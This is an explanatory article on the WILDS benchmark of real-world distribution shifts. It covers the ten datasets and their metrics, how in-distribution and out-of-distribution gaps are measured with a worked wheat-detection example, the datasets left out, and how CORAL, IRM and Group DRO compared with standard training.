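# Results from the WILDS benchmark of real-world distribution shifts

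## What is the WILDS benchmark?

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets for measuring how well machine learning models perform on data unlike their training data. Researchers at Stanford University and collaborating institutions released the first version in December 2020. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes the benchmark's design and reports the scores of standard models on it. The data come from practical applications, including wildlife photography, cancer diagnosis, satellite mapping, comment moderation and code completion. In nine of the datasets, the test examples come from cameras, hospitals, users, countries, years or code repositories that do not appear in the training set. In the tenth, the training and test sets contain the same groups, and the score depends on the group where the model does worst.

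Machine learning usually relies on the assumption that a model's training data and the data it processes in use follow the same statistical distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the two distributions. For example, ecologists photograph animals with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, and use a model to identify the species in each photo. They typically train the model on photos from existing cameras and then run it on photos from new ones, where the light, angle, vegetation and mix of species all differ. In their conference talk *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, David, Kundaje and colleagues reported that a standard model scored 47.0% on new photos from its training cameras and 31.0% on photos from new cameras. Both figures are macro F1 scores, which give rare species the same weight as common ones.

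Each camera in this example is a domain, meaning a labelled source of data. Depending on the dataset, a domain can also be a hospital, a user, a country or a code repository. Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), ignores domains. Given n training examples with inputs x_i and labels y_i, it looks for the model parameters θ that minimize the average loss

(1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

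where f_θ(x_i) is the model's prediction and ℓ measures how far that prediction lies from the label. A camera with ten thousand photos therefore has a hundred times the influence of a camera with a hundred.

In-distribution (ID) performance is the score when training and test data match. Out-of-distribution (OOD) performance is the score on the shifted test set, by the dataset's official metric. The ID–OOD gap is ID performance minus OOD performance, and it is 16.0 points for the camera trap dataset. Koh and colleagues decided what counts as "matching" separately for each dataset.

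### Training and test data as mixtures of domains

One formal setting covers all ten datasets. Each domain d has a fixed distribution P_d over inputs and labels, and the training and test distributions are two mixtures of these:

P_train = Σ_d q_train(d) · P_d

P_test = Σ_d q_test(d) · P_d

The weight q_train(d) is the probability that a training example comes from domain d, and q_test(d) is the same probability for a test example. The training domains are those with q_train(d) > 0, and the test domains are those with q_test(d) > 0. Because every P_d stays fixed, the training and test distributions can differ only in their weights. If a hospital's data change because it buys a new scanner, one can treat the hospital before and after the purchase as two domains.

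In domain generalization, the training and test data share no domains, so the model has to perform well on domains it wasn't trained on. In the camera trap dataset, for example, the training photos come from over 200 cameras, none of which took the test photos.

In a subpopulation shift, every test domain is also a training domain, and only the proportions change. A model's accuracy on a mixture is the weighted average of its accuracies on the separate domains. If a model is right 95% of the time on a domain that makes up 90% of the data, and 60% of the time on the other, its overall accuracy is 91.5%. If the proportions are swapped, its accuracy drops to 63.5%. It can't fall below 60% for any mixture of the two domains, because that is its accuracy on the worse one. Researchers therefore usually judge models under subpopulation shift by their accuracy on the worst-served group. Toxic comment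 detection is the only task in WILDS that is purely a subpopulation shift. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes the typical failure, in which a model that does well on average may still flag harmless comments because they mention Black people.

Hybrid datasets arise when a domain label has more than one part. In FMoW, a set of satellite images, each domain is a pair of year and region. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, so no pair occurs in both sets, and the task is domain generalization across years. All five regions occur in both sets, but there are far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. Koh and colleagues therefore score a model by its accuracy in the region where it does worst. David and colleagues presented figures in which a standard model correctly classified 55.7% of the test images from the Americas and 32.3%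 of those from Africa.

### The ten datasets

The table follows the paper and the dataset descriptions on the WILDS website.

| Dataset | Input | Prediction | Domain | Type of shift | Official metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Camera trap photo | Animal species (182 classes) | Camera | Domain generalization | Macro F1 |
| Camelyon17 | Small patch of a lymph node slide | Tumour or no tumour | Hospital | Domain generalization | Average accuracy |
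| RxRx1 | Microscope image of cells | Genetic treatment (1,139 classes) | Experimental batch | Domain generalization | Average accuracy |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecular graph | Results of 128 biochemical assays | Scaffold (a cluster of structurally similar molecules) | Domain generalization | Average precision, averaged over assays |
| GlobalWheat | Overhead photo of a wheat field | Box around each wheat head | Imaging session (one place, time and sensor) | Domain generalization | Detection accuracy, averaged over sessions |
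| CivilComments | Online comment | Toxic or not | Demographic identities mentioned | Subpopulation shift | Worst-group accuracy |
| FMoW | Satellite image | Building or land use (62 classes) | Year and region | Hybrid | Worst-region accuracy |
| PovertyMap | Satellite image | Index of asset wealth | Country, and urban or rural area | Hybrid | Lower of the urban and rural correlations |
| Amazon | Text of a product review | Star rating, 1 to 5 | Reviewer | Hybrid | 10th percentile of per-reviewer accuracy |
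| Py150 | Python source code | Next token | GitHub repository | Hybrid | Accuracy on class and method names |

The number of domains varies widely between datasets. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) lists five hospitals in Camelyon17, three of them in the training set, and 120,084 scaffolds in OGB-MolPCBA. Three domains give an algorithm little information for learning what varies between domains. In CivilComments, the domain label records which of eight identities a comment mentions (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, White). It does not indicate who wrote the comment.

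### What the metrics measure

Plain accuracy, the share of correct predictions, would hide the failures that matter most in several of these applications.

Macro F1 guards against neglect of rare classes. The F1 score of a class combines precision, the share of the model's uses of a label that are right, with recall, the share of the class's true examples that the model finds. With TP true positives, FP false positives and FN false negatives,

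F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN).

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. Suppose a model is given 90 photos of deer and 10 of leopards, and it labels every deer correctly but mistakes eight leopards for deer. Its accuracy is 92%. Its F1 score is 180/188, or 0.957, for deer and 4/12, or 0.333, for leopards, so its macro F1 is 0.645. Koh and colleagues chose this metric for iWildCam because rare and endangered species are the most important to monitor accurately.

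Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over a fixed list of groups. If a model classifies 760 of 800 comments correctly in one group, 120 of 150 in another and 25 of 50 in a third, its overall accuracy is 90.5% but its worst-group accuracy is 50%. In CivilComments, each of the eight identities yields two groups, the toxic comments that mention it and the non-toxic comments that mention it. The sixteen groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities. Worst-region accuracy in FMoW is the same calculation over five regions.

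For the Amazon dataset, the evaluation computes the model's accuracy on each reviewer's reviews and then takes the 10th percentile, which about nine-tenths of reviewers reach or exceed. If eleven reviewers have accuracies of 40, 55, 65, 70, 70, 75, 75, 80, 80, 85 and 90%, the average is about 71% and the 10th percentile is 55%, the second-lowest value. With hundreds or thousands of reviewers, the lowest accuracy would depend heavily on chance, because one person may have written only a few of the test reviews. The 10th percentile is more stable and still reflects poor performance on some reviewers.

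Average precision measures how well a model ranks the molecules that test positive in an assay above those that test negative. In GlobalWheat, a predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with a true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, reaches a fixed threshold. PovertyMap uses the Pearson correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth, computed separately for urban and rural places.

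### How the authors chose the datasets

Many benchmarks for distribution shift existed in 2020, but the popular ones mostly used artificial shifts. Colored MNIST changes the colours of handwritten digits, and ImageNet-C corrupts photographs with noise. One task in PACS is to classify photos after training only on cartoons and other stylized pictures. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that such shifts are convenient and easy to control, and that studying them can be useful because, for instance, training on artificially blurred images can improve performance on naturally blurry ones.

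"WILDS: A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts" warns that success on an artificial shift may not carry over to a real one. It cites experiments in which models withstood image corruptions but not a change of dataset, and a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently harmed it on satellite images. It also points to train-test splits that no practitioner would choose. For example, someone could train a pedestrian detector on daytime photos and test it at night, but any reasonable training set would contain both. Most existing benchmarks also dealt with object recognition, so they could not show whether a general-purpose method works on text, molecules or code.

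The authors therefore worked with specialists in each application and applied three criteria. The split had to cause a substantial drop in the performance of standard models. It also had to be relevant to the real world, with both the split and the metric matching a plausible use. The last criterion, "potential leverage", was that an algorithm must have some chance of doing better. No model can generalize to arbitrary shifts, so every dataset has training data from several domains, with domain labels and other metadata. An algorithm can use the labels to find features that change from camera to camera and rely on them less, or to make performance more even across groups.

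Datasets that meet these rules can still simplify the real task. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that ecologists may ultimately want to estimate how many animals of each species there are, and that labelling single photos is only a useful step towards this. Camelyon17 consists of small image patches, half of them containing tumour, whereas pathologists examine whole slides.

WILDS includes only shifts that cause a substantial drop in performance, so the WILDS paper examines some real shifts that did little damage but leaves them out of the benchmark. In BDD100K, a driving dataset, the change from day to night caused no substantial drop once the training set was diverse enough. The paper also excludes a dataset on predicting weapon possession in police stops, because its racial disparities came from biased data and not from the shift. The performance gaps in WILDS therefore show that real shifts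 can be harmful, but not how common harmful shifts are, since the datasets were chosen for their gaps.

### Releases

*WILDS v1.0 Release* (Sagawa, 2020) announced the first seven datasets on 14 December 2020, along with an open-source Python package. The package downloads the data, divides it into fixed training and test sets, and computes the official metric. It also includes default models, so researchers can compare training methods while holding everything else constant.

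Version 1.1 of the software followed on 10 March 2021, according to the release list in piwheels' *wilds*. It added Py150, and the WILDS team warned users that it also made incompatible changes to some existing datasets to speed up training. Amazon, for example, had about 1.4 million reviews in the first version of the paper and has about 540,000 in the later one by Sagawa and colleagues. Scores from December 2020 are therefore a poor baseline for anything newer.

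Version 1.2 of WILDS, released on 19 July 2021, added GlobalWheat and RxRx1, bringing the total to ten datasets (Sagawa, 2021, *WILDS v1.2 Release + ICML Announcement*). Koh, Sagawa and colleagues presented all ten that week at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) (2021, *WILDS*).

In December 2021, *WILDS v2.0 Release* (Koh, 2021) announced the last major extension, which added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the datasets. Py150 received none because the next token in code completion data always serves as the label, and RxRx1 received none because unlabeled images for its task are not typically available. The labeled data and metrics did not change. According to the WILDS release notes, all results from versions 1.x are therefore directly comparable with later ones, but this cannot be true of every version 1.0 score because of the changes made in March 2021.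 The current WILDS package still has the same ten datasets, but the team no longer actively maintains the public leaderboard.

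## How is the performance gap measured?

A model can score lower on new data because the data differ from its training data or because they are harder for any model. Only the first kind of loss is due to distribution shift. Koh and colleagues therefore looked for in-distribution (ID) scores that would keep differences in difficulty from affecting the measured gap, but they could not obtain such scores for every dataset.

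The usual method is to hold back some data from the training domains, and then to test the model both on these and on the test domains. It takes only one trained model, but one of the two test sets may be harder than the other. Let S(A, B) be the score of a model trained on data from A and tested on data from B. The usual gap has two parts:

S(train, train) − S(train, test) = [S(train, train) − S(test, test)] + [S(test, test) − S(train, test)]

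The first bracket measures the difference in difficulty, because each score in it comes from a model trained on the same kind of data it is tested on. The second bracket measures the effect of the shift, because only the training data change.

Suppose a tumour detector scores 90% on held-out slides from its training hospitals and 80% on slides from a new hospital. The usual method compares these two scores and reports a gap of 10 points. If a detector trained at the new hospital would score 82% there, the shift accounts for only 2 of those points, and the other 8 come from harder slides. If it would score 95%, the shift lowers accuracy by 15 points, and the usual method underestimates the drop by a third because the new slides are easier.

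Keeping the test data fixed removes this ambiguity. *MetaShift* (2022) did this in experiments on photographs, changing only the training photos. As those photos became less like the test photos, a standard model's accuracy at telling buses from trucks fell from 95.0% to 60.9%, a drop that the difficulty of the test photos can't explain.

*Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap* (2022) studies neural networks that reconstruct images from incomplete measurements. Adding data from the test distribution to the training set substantially improved results for four natural shifts, but made almost no difference for a set of examples selected because they were hard to reconstruct. The low scores on those examples were therefore due almost entirely to their difficulty rather than to distribution shift.

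### Five ways to obtain an ID score

Koh and colleagues describe five comparisons.

| Comparison | Data the model trains on | Data behind the ID score |
|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Test distribution | Test distribution |
| Mixed-to-test | Training and test distributions | Test distribution |
| Train-to-train | Training distribution | Held-out data from the training distribution |
| Average | Training distribution | All groups together, instead of the worst group |
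| Random split | All data, shuffled | All data, shuffled |

The test-to-test comparison isolates the effect of the shift most directly, but it is only fair if the training set from the test domains is as large as the official training set. None of the WILDS datasets has that much data from its test domains, so Koh and colleagues never used it. In CivilComments, for example, fewer than 4% of the training comments mention Black people, and a model trained on those alone would do badly for lack of data.

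Mixed-to-test needs fewer labels. The researchers move part of the test data into the training set, remove a similar number of the original training examples, and test on the remaining test data. This also shows whether a single model can handle both distributions. However, the test set is smaller, and the ID score is probably too low because the model has to fit both distributions at once. *WOODS* (2022), a later benchmark for time series, measures its gap in a similar way, with an ID model trained on all domains and tested on the test domain. It argues against test-to-test because the resulting score may be unattainable.

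The train-to-train comparison takes little compute because both scores come from the same model, but it doesn't control for difficulty. This matters less when many domains are split randomly between training and testing. Koh and colleagues randomly assigned 243 cameras to training and 48 to testing in iWildCam, and 5,477 code repositories to training and 2,471 to testing in Py150. One random set of cameras or repositories should be about as hard as another, at least when the sets are large.

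The average comparison applies when the official metric is performance on a group on which the model performs poorly. It uses the model's average performance as the in-distribution (ID) score. It requires no extra training, but some groups may be harder than others for any model.

A random split shuffles all the data into new training and test sets, regardless of domain. Koh and colleagues used one for OGB-MolPCBA, partly to match earlier research on that dataset and partly because each test scaffold contains only one molecule, so its data can't be divided between training and testing. The shuffled test set differs from the official one, so it may be easier or harder.

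### A worked example: detecting wheat heads

GlobalWheat's training set has 2,943 photos from 18 imaging sessions in Europe, and its test set has 1,434 photos from 21 sessions in North America and Australia. Koh and colleagues trained Faster-RCNN, a standard object detector, to draw a box around each wheat head (the part of the plant that contains the grain).

The accuracy for one photo is

TP / (TP + FN + FP),

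where TP is the number of wheat heads found, FN the number missed, and FP the number of predicted boxes that match no wheat head. If a photo contains 40 wheat heads and the model finds 30 of them and draws five false boxes, its accuracy is 30/45, or 66.7%. The official score averages the photos within each session and then averages the sessions.

In the train-to-train comparison, the model scored 77.1% on held-out European photos and 51.2% on the test photos, a gap of 25.9 points. Some of this gap could come from the test photos being harder, because planting density differs between regions and wheat heads are harder to tell apart where they grow close together.

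For the mixed-to-test comparison, Koh and colleagues randomly divided each test session in half. They put one half into the training set in place of existing photos and kept the other half, 720 photos, for testing. On those 720 photos, the model trained on the mixture scored 63.3% and the model trained only on European photos scored 49.6%, a gap of 13.7 points.

If the mixed model's score stands in for S(test, test), the loss divides as follows:

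77.1 − 49.6 = (77.1 − 63.3) + (63.3 − 49.6)

27.5 = 13.8 + 13.7

The total is 27.5 points rather than 25.9 because the European model did slightly worse on this half of the test set than on the whole. Training on photos from the test sessions recovers about half of the loss. The remaining 13.8 points may not all be due to difficulty, since only about a quarter of the mixed training set came from the test sessions. With more such photos, the mixed model might have scored higher, which would have increased the estimated effect of the shift.

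Koh and colleagues conclude from their mixed-to-test results that the lower OOD scores are not due to intrinsically harder test sets. That conclusion is too strong for the wheat dataset. The results show that the shift lowers performance substantially, but they don't rule out a difference in test-set difficulty with an effect of similar size.

The scores for single sessions make the distinction clearer. The table gives eight of the 21.

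| Session | Country | Mixed-to-test accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usask_1 | Canada | 78.3 | 77.1 | 1.2 |
| KSU_1 | United States | 73.5 | 53.2 | 20.3 |
| KSU_2 | United States | 73.6 | 52.7 | 20.9 |
| KSU_3 | United States | 73.3 | 48.9 | 24.4 |
| KSU_4 | United States | 68.3 | 48.7 | 19.6 |
| Terraref_1 | United States | 48.9 | 17.9 | 31.0 |
| Terraref_2 | United States | 34.7 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
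| UQ_10 | Australia | 61.7 | 39.6 | 22.1 |

The Terraref photos, from Maricopa, Arizona, are hard even for a model trained on other photos from the same sessions. Koh and colleagues attribute this to strong contrast and to wheat heads hidden under leaves. The KSU photos, from Manhattan, Kansas, are much easier for a model trained on similar photos, but the model trained on European photos loses about 20 points or more on them.

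Terraref_2 and KSU_4 have almost the same mixed-to-test gap, although the European model scores 16.0% on Terraref_2 and 48.7% on KSU_4. The Terraref_2 score is 61.1 points below the European score of 77.1%, a difference more than three times the mixed-to-test gap. A low OOD score is therefore a poor predictor of how much training on data from the test domain would help.

It's less clear what about the new locations lowers performance. The four KSU sessions differ mainly in the wheat's stage of growth, and their gaps are similar, so growth stage is probably not the main cause. Location has a large effect, but wheat variety and camera equipment vary with it. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) offers a way to take this analysis further, by dividing a performance loss into the parts due to harder but familiar examples, a changed relationship between inputs and correct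 answers, and examples that were rare or absent in training.

Some session scores are unreliable. UQ_2, an Australian session, has only eight photos in the halved test set, and 88% of the session's photos contain no wheat heads. An empty photo scores either 0% or 100%, so one false box can change the session's average considerably. UQ_2 still counts as much towards the final score as Usask_1, which has 100 photos.

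The size of the gap also depends on which new continents the model is tested on. On the validation photos, which come from Asia and Africa, the European model scored 68.6%, only 8.5 points below its score on held-out European photos. This slightly understates the gap, because Koh and colleagues used the validation photos to choose the model's settings.

Koh and colleagues also tried Group DRO, a method that focuses on the training session with the highest loss. It scored 47.9% on the full test set, compared with 51.2% for standard training. They did not use data augmentation, which artificially varies the training photos, but they note that earlier experiments with it on the first version of the wheat dataset also found gaps.

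### The gaps on all ten datasets

The table shows the 2021 results for standard training, with datasets grouped by ID comparison. Each score is in the dataset's official metric, except the ID scores for CivilComments and Amazon, which are average accuracies. All scores are percentages apart from PovertyMap's, which are correlations.

| Dataset | ID comparison | Gap | ID score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
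| RxRx1 | Mixed-to-test | 9.9 | 39.8 (0.2) | 29.9 (0.4) |
| GlobalWheat | Mixed-to-test | 13.7 | 63.3 (1.7) | 49.6 (1.9) |
| FMoW | Mixed-to-test | 16.3 | 48.6 (0.9) | 32.3 (1.3) |
| PovertyMap | Mixed-to-test | 0.15 | 0.60 (0.06) | 0.45 (0.06) |
| iWildCam | Train-to-train | 16.0 | 47.0 (1.4) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| Py150 | Train-to-train | 7.5 | 75.4 (0.4) | 67.9 (0.1) |
| Camelyon17 | Train-to-train | 22.9 | 93.2 (5.2) | 70.3 (6.4) |
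| CivilComments | Average | 36.2 | 92.2 (0.1) | 56.0 (3.6) |
| Amazon | Average | 18.1 | 71.9 (0.1) | 53.8 (0.8) |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Random split | 7.2 | 34.4 (0.9) | 27.2 (0.3) |

The numbers in parentheses are standard deviations across training runs that differ only in their seed, except for PovertyMap, whose runs use five different divisions of the countries. Most datasets had three runs, but CivilComments had five and Camelyon17 had ten. Dividing a standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs gives the standard error of the average. For GlobalWheat, the standard error of the gap is about 1.5 points, so random variation between runs can't explain a gap of 13.7 points. The standard error doesn't measure how the gap would change with other test countries.

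Model selection also affects the gaps. Koh and colleagues chose the training settings and the stopping point by performance on a separate OOD validation set. This favours the OOD score, so they describe their gaps as slight underestimates. The effect is large on Camelyon17, where selecting models on ID validation data instead raised the ID score to 98.7% and lowered the OOD score to 65.8%, widening the gap from 22.9 to 32.9 points.

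### Why the gaps can't be ranked or averaged

Performance gaps can't be compared directly across datasets that use different metrics. CivilComments has a gap of 36.2 points in worst-group accuracy and OGB-MolPCBA has a gap of 7.2 points in average precision, so the shift in CivilComments is not necessarily five times as harmful. PovertyMap's results are correlations, which are not percentages. Even on a single dataset, the gap depends on the metric. The iWildCam models lose 16.0 points of macro F1 on new cameras but only 4.1 points of ordinary accuracy.

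The choice of ID comparison affects the gap just as much. A train-to-train comparison would nearly double the GlobalWheat gap and raise the FMoW gap from 16.3 to 26.0 points, but it would lower the PovertyMap gap from 0.15 to 0.12. No single correction could therefore put all ten gaps on the same scale, and their average would have no clear meaning.

In RxRx1, too, the train-to-train comparison gives the smaller gap. The biotechnology company Recursion ran the same experiment in 51 batches and photographed each well of treated cells at two sites. The official training set has one site per well from 33 batches. A model trained on it scored 35.9% on the other site in those batches and 29.9% on 14 test batches, a gap of 6.0 points. Koh and colleagues then replaced 14 of the training batches with one site per well from the test batches. The new model scored 39.8% on the other site in the test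 batches, 9.9 points above the first model's 29.9%.

The WILDS paper attributes the difference between the in-distribution (ID) scores of 35.9% and 39.8% mainly to the mix of cell types, since the test batches contain slightly more of an easy type, HUVEC, and slightly less of a hard one, U2OS. But the mix can explain only part of the difference. HUVEC makes up 16 of the 33 training batches and 7 of the 14 test batches, while U2OS makes up 3 of 33 and 1 of 14. Even if a model were always wrong on U2OS and always right on every other type, this change would raise its average by only about 2 points, not 3.9. Both ID scores also come from wells that the model saw in training, though imaged at a different site, so they may partly reflect features peculiar to those wells.

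### What the weaker comparisons leave uncertain

Only four of the ten gaps come from mixed-to-test comparisons: those for RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW and PovertyMap.

For iWildCam and Py150, the random assignment of domains is a good reason to expect equal difficulty. This reason is stronger for Py150, which has thousands of repositories, than for iWildCam, which has only 48 test cameras that vary greatly in their animals and number of photos. Koh and colleagues expected the iWildCam gap to remain in a test-to-test comparison because it is so large, but they left measuring its exact size to future work.

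Camelyon17 has only one test hospital, so differences in difficulty between hospitals can't average out. A separate mixed-to-test check, which added one slide from that hospital to the training set, gave a gap of 11.9 points instead of the headline 22.9. Because one slide is very little data, 11.9 is probably too low. The shift does hurt performance, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

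The gap for OGB-MolPCBA is probably also an underestimate. At least a tenth of its molecules have a scaffold that no other molecule in the dataset has. When a random split puts one of these molecules in the test set, its scaffold is absent from the training set. The ID score therefore partly reflects the difficulty that the official split is meant to test.

The average comparison leaves the most room for doubt. In CivilComments, people may disagree more often about whether a comment is toxic when it mentions certain identities. If so, no model could reach 92.2% accuracy on every group. The 36.2-point gap shows that the model is far less accurate on some groups than on others, but it doesn't show how much of the difference better training could remove.

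For Amazon, both scores in the table come from the same new reviewers. The 18.1-point gap is the difference between the model's average accuracy and its accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer, so it doesn't include the loss from moving from familiar reviewers to new ones. Part of the gap is due to chance, because the test set has only 75 reviews per reviewer. Koh and colleagues calculated that if the model were equally accurate for everyone, random variation would still put the 10th percentile at 65.4%, which is 6.5 points below the average. The other 11.6 points reflect real differences between reviewers, but some people may write reviews that reveal little about their star rating.

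### Datasets left out of WILDS

Apart from shifts that did little damage, Koh and colleagues excluded datasets where they couldn't attribute the damage to the shift.

In a New York dataset for predicting weapon possession in police stops, performance differed widely between racial groups and between locations, as it might under a subpopulation shift. But when Koh and colleagues trained models on the groups or locations with the worst results, the disparities did not shrink. The groups with the worst results were also not rare in the data, since Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up more than 90% of the stops.

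The more likely explanation is that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. Black people stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon were five times less likely to have one than White people stopped on the same suspicion. With only a train-to-train or average comparison, researchers could have mistaken this problem for a distribution shift.

Another dataset concerned where regulatory proteins bind to DNA in different cell types. Koh and colleagues studied two proteins, using 14 maps of binding sites across the genome, and generally found a performance gap on new cell types. However, they could not train a model that worked on all the cell types at once, even when the training data included all of them. The difficulty of the task also varied greatly with the choice of test cells. The gap might therefore have reflected an inadequate model or inadequate inputs.

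In the driving dataset BDD100K, models had to list the kinds of object visible in each image. Changes from day to night and changes of driver, weather and location caused no substantial drop in performance. Other researchers had found drops on the same dataset when models had to locate or outline objects, which are usually harder tasks. Whether a change in the images hurts performance can therefore depend on the task.

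Last, Koh and colleagues tested shifts in customer reviews, using Amazon reviews from new product categories or later periods and Yelp reviews from new users or later periods. Many of these shifts caused only modest drops in performance. The benchmark includes the shift to new Amazon reviewers, where accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was far below the average.

These exclusions make sense for a benchmark meant for developing better methods, since a method can't close a gap that doesn't exist. Estimating how often real-world shifts hurt performance would require a different sample of practical uses, chosen before anyone knew how the models would perform.

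The selection also extends to test domains within a dataset. For Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its images looked the most distinctive. The resulting gap therefore shows how much performance can drop at an unusual hospital, but it is a poor estimate of the drop at a typical one.

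## Did the first robustness methods beat standard training?

In most cases they did not. Koh and colleagues trained models with CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, three established methods that use domain labels to make models more robust, and compared them with standard training. Outside CivilComments, only one of these methods' 25 average scores was higher than the score for standard training on the same dataset. On CivilComments all three methods beat standard training, mainly because they sampled the training data more evenly.

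Standard training (ERM) minimizes a weighted average of the losses on the separate training domains. If R_d(θ) is the average loss on training domain d, and n_d of the n training examples come from that domain, the ERM objective is

Σ_d (n_d / n) · R_d(θ).

At each step, the training program draws a small random sample of examples, called a minibatch, and moves the parameters a short way in the direction that reduces the loss on it:

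θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ (average loss on the minibatch),

where η is the learning rate. ERM copes with a shift if the patterns that work best on average in the training domains also hold in the test domains. CORAL, IRM and Group DRO each replace the average loss with a different objective, and each relies on a different assumption about the shift.

### CORAL

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, and a final layer computes the prediction from them. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, adds a penalty if the features have different statistics in different domains. Sun and Saenko, in *Deep CORAL* (2016), had labeled data from one domain and unlabeled data from the domain where they wanted to use the model. They penalized the distance between the two covariance matrices:

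ℓ_CORAL = ‖C_S − C_T‖²_F / (4k²).

C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the features in the source and target domains, k is the number of features, and ‖·‖²_F is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A covariance matrix shows how much each feature varies and how closely each pair of features varies together.

In domain generalization there are no data from the test domains, so Koh and colleagues compared the training domains with each other. Their version also penalizes differences in the means. For domains a and b with feature means μ_a and μ_b, a common form of the penalty is

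P(a, b) = ‖μ_a − μ_b‖² / k + ‖C_a − C_b‖²_F / k²,

and the full objective is

average loss + λ · (average of P(a, b) over pairs of training domains).

At each step, the program draws examples from several domains, computes the mean and covariance of the features in each, adds the weighted penalty to the loss, and updates the whole network. The penalty weight λ balances aligning the domains against what *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) calls classification accuracy on the source domain. If λ is very large, the model can minimize the objective by giving every input the same features, which makes useful predictions impossible.

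CORAL should help if the differences between domains are unrelated to the label, as when one camera takes darker photos than another. It can do harm if the mix of labels differs between domains. If one camera photographs mostly impalas and another mostly ocelots, making their features look alike removes information about the species.

### IRM

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) allows the features to be distributed differently in each domain, but it looks for features for which the same classifier is best everywhere. Ideally, it would find features Φ and a classifier w that

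minimize Σ_d R_d(w∘Φ), where w is also the best classifier on Φ in every training domain.

This problem is hard to solve because each condition contains a minimization of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues, in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), therefore replaced the conditions with a penalty. In their practical version, IRMv1, Φ is the model's whole output and w is a single number that multiplies it:

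Σ_d [ R_d(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R_d(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The gradient shows whether scaling the model's outputs up or down would reduce the loss on domain d. If it is zero in every domain, rescaling would not reduce the loss in any of them.

Suppose a model predicts whether a photo shows an impala from one cue, a waterhole in the background. Impalas appear in 90% of the waterhole photos at camera A and 70% at camera B, and both cameras have the same number of photos. With squared error as the loss, ERM predicts 0.8 for both. The gradient is then 2 · 0.8 · (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.16 for camera A and +0.16 for camera B. These cancel out in the average, so ERM keeps the prediction at 0.8. IRM squares the gradients before adding them, so the penalty is 0.0512λ. A cue with the same relation to the label at both cameras, such as the shape of the horns, would add no penalty.

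Each training step estimates the squared gradient from a few examples, and squaring one noisy estimate gives a result that is too large on average. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore multiply gradients from two random minibatches of the same domain, whose errors are independent, and add the product to the loss.

Besides a suitable penalty weight, IRM needs features for which the same classifier is best in every domain. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) identifies the existence of such features as an implicit assumption of IRM. The training domains must also be varied enough to expose the misleading cues. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) cites a result by Rosenfeld and colleagues that IRMv1 with a fixed linear classifier is guaranteed to find the invariant solution only if there are more training domains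 than misleading correlations. Camelyon17 has only three training domains, each a hospital.

Another problem arises when a model fits its training data perfectly. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) cites earlier proofs that the IRMv1 penalty can't distinguish between solutions with zero training loss. If such solutions exist, IRMv1 and ERM have the same set of best models.

### Group DRO

Group DRO minimizes the loss of the group where the model does worst:

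min_θ max_g R_g(θ).

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the test data are a mixture of the training groups in unknown proportions. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so a model with a low loss on that group has a low loss on every mixture.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a simplified version, which finds the group with the highest loss and trains only on that group until the next check. The actual algorithm shifts its attention gradually. It keeps a weight q_g for each group, and the weights add up to 1. Each training step has four parts:

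1. Draw a group g, with equal probability for each group, and then an example from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q · ℓ), where ℓ is the model's loss on the example and η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Update the model: θ ← θ − η_θ · q_g · ∇_θ ℓ.

*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) gives a version for minibatches with a step size of 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues also used. It multiplies each weight by exp(0.01 · ℓ_g), where ℓ_g is the average loss of group g in the minibatch. A group with no examples in the minibatch counts as having zero loss, so its weight shrinks slightly when the program rescales the weights. If two groups start with equal weights and have constant losses of 2.0 and 0.5, the harder group's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.504 after one step, 0.82 after 100 and 0.99 after 300.

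Like IRM, Group DRO gets no training signal once the training loss reaches zero. Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this by training models to tell blond hair from dark hair in celebrity portraits. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos showed blond men. When the models fit the training data perfectly, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both ERM and Group DRO. When training stopped early, it was 88.3% with Group DRO and 25.0% with ERM. Koh and colleagues used early stopping for the same reason.

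These results come from a subpopulation shift, the kind of shift Group DRO assumes. Its guarantee does not extend to new cameras or hospitals, because the test data are not a mixture of the training domains. Group DRO may still help if the hardest training domain resembles the test domains. If that domain is hard because its labels are noisy, giving it extra weight does not help.

### How Koh and colleagues ran the comparison

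The WILDS researchers tuned standard training (ERM) first. On iWildCam, Camelyon17, GlobalWheat and Py150, for example, they tried nine combinations of learning rate and regularization strength, and on RxRx1 they tried twelve that also varied the length of the warm-up. They generally reused the best ERM settings for the other methods. They tried penalty weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 for CORAL and 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for IRM, and they left Group DRO's step size at 0.01. On OGB-MolPCBA, however, they also tuned dropout, a form of regularization, separately for each method.

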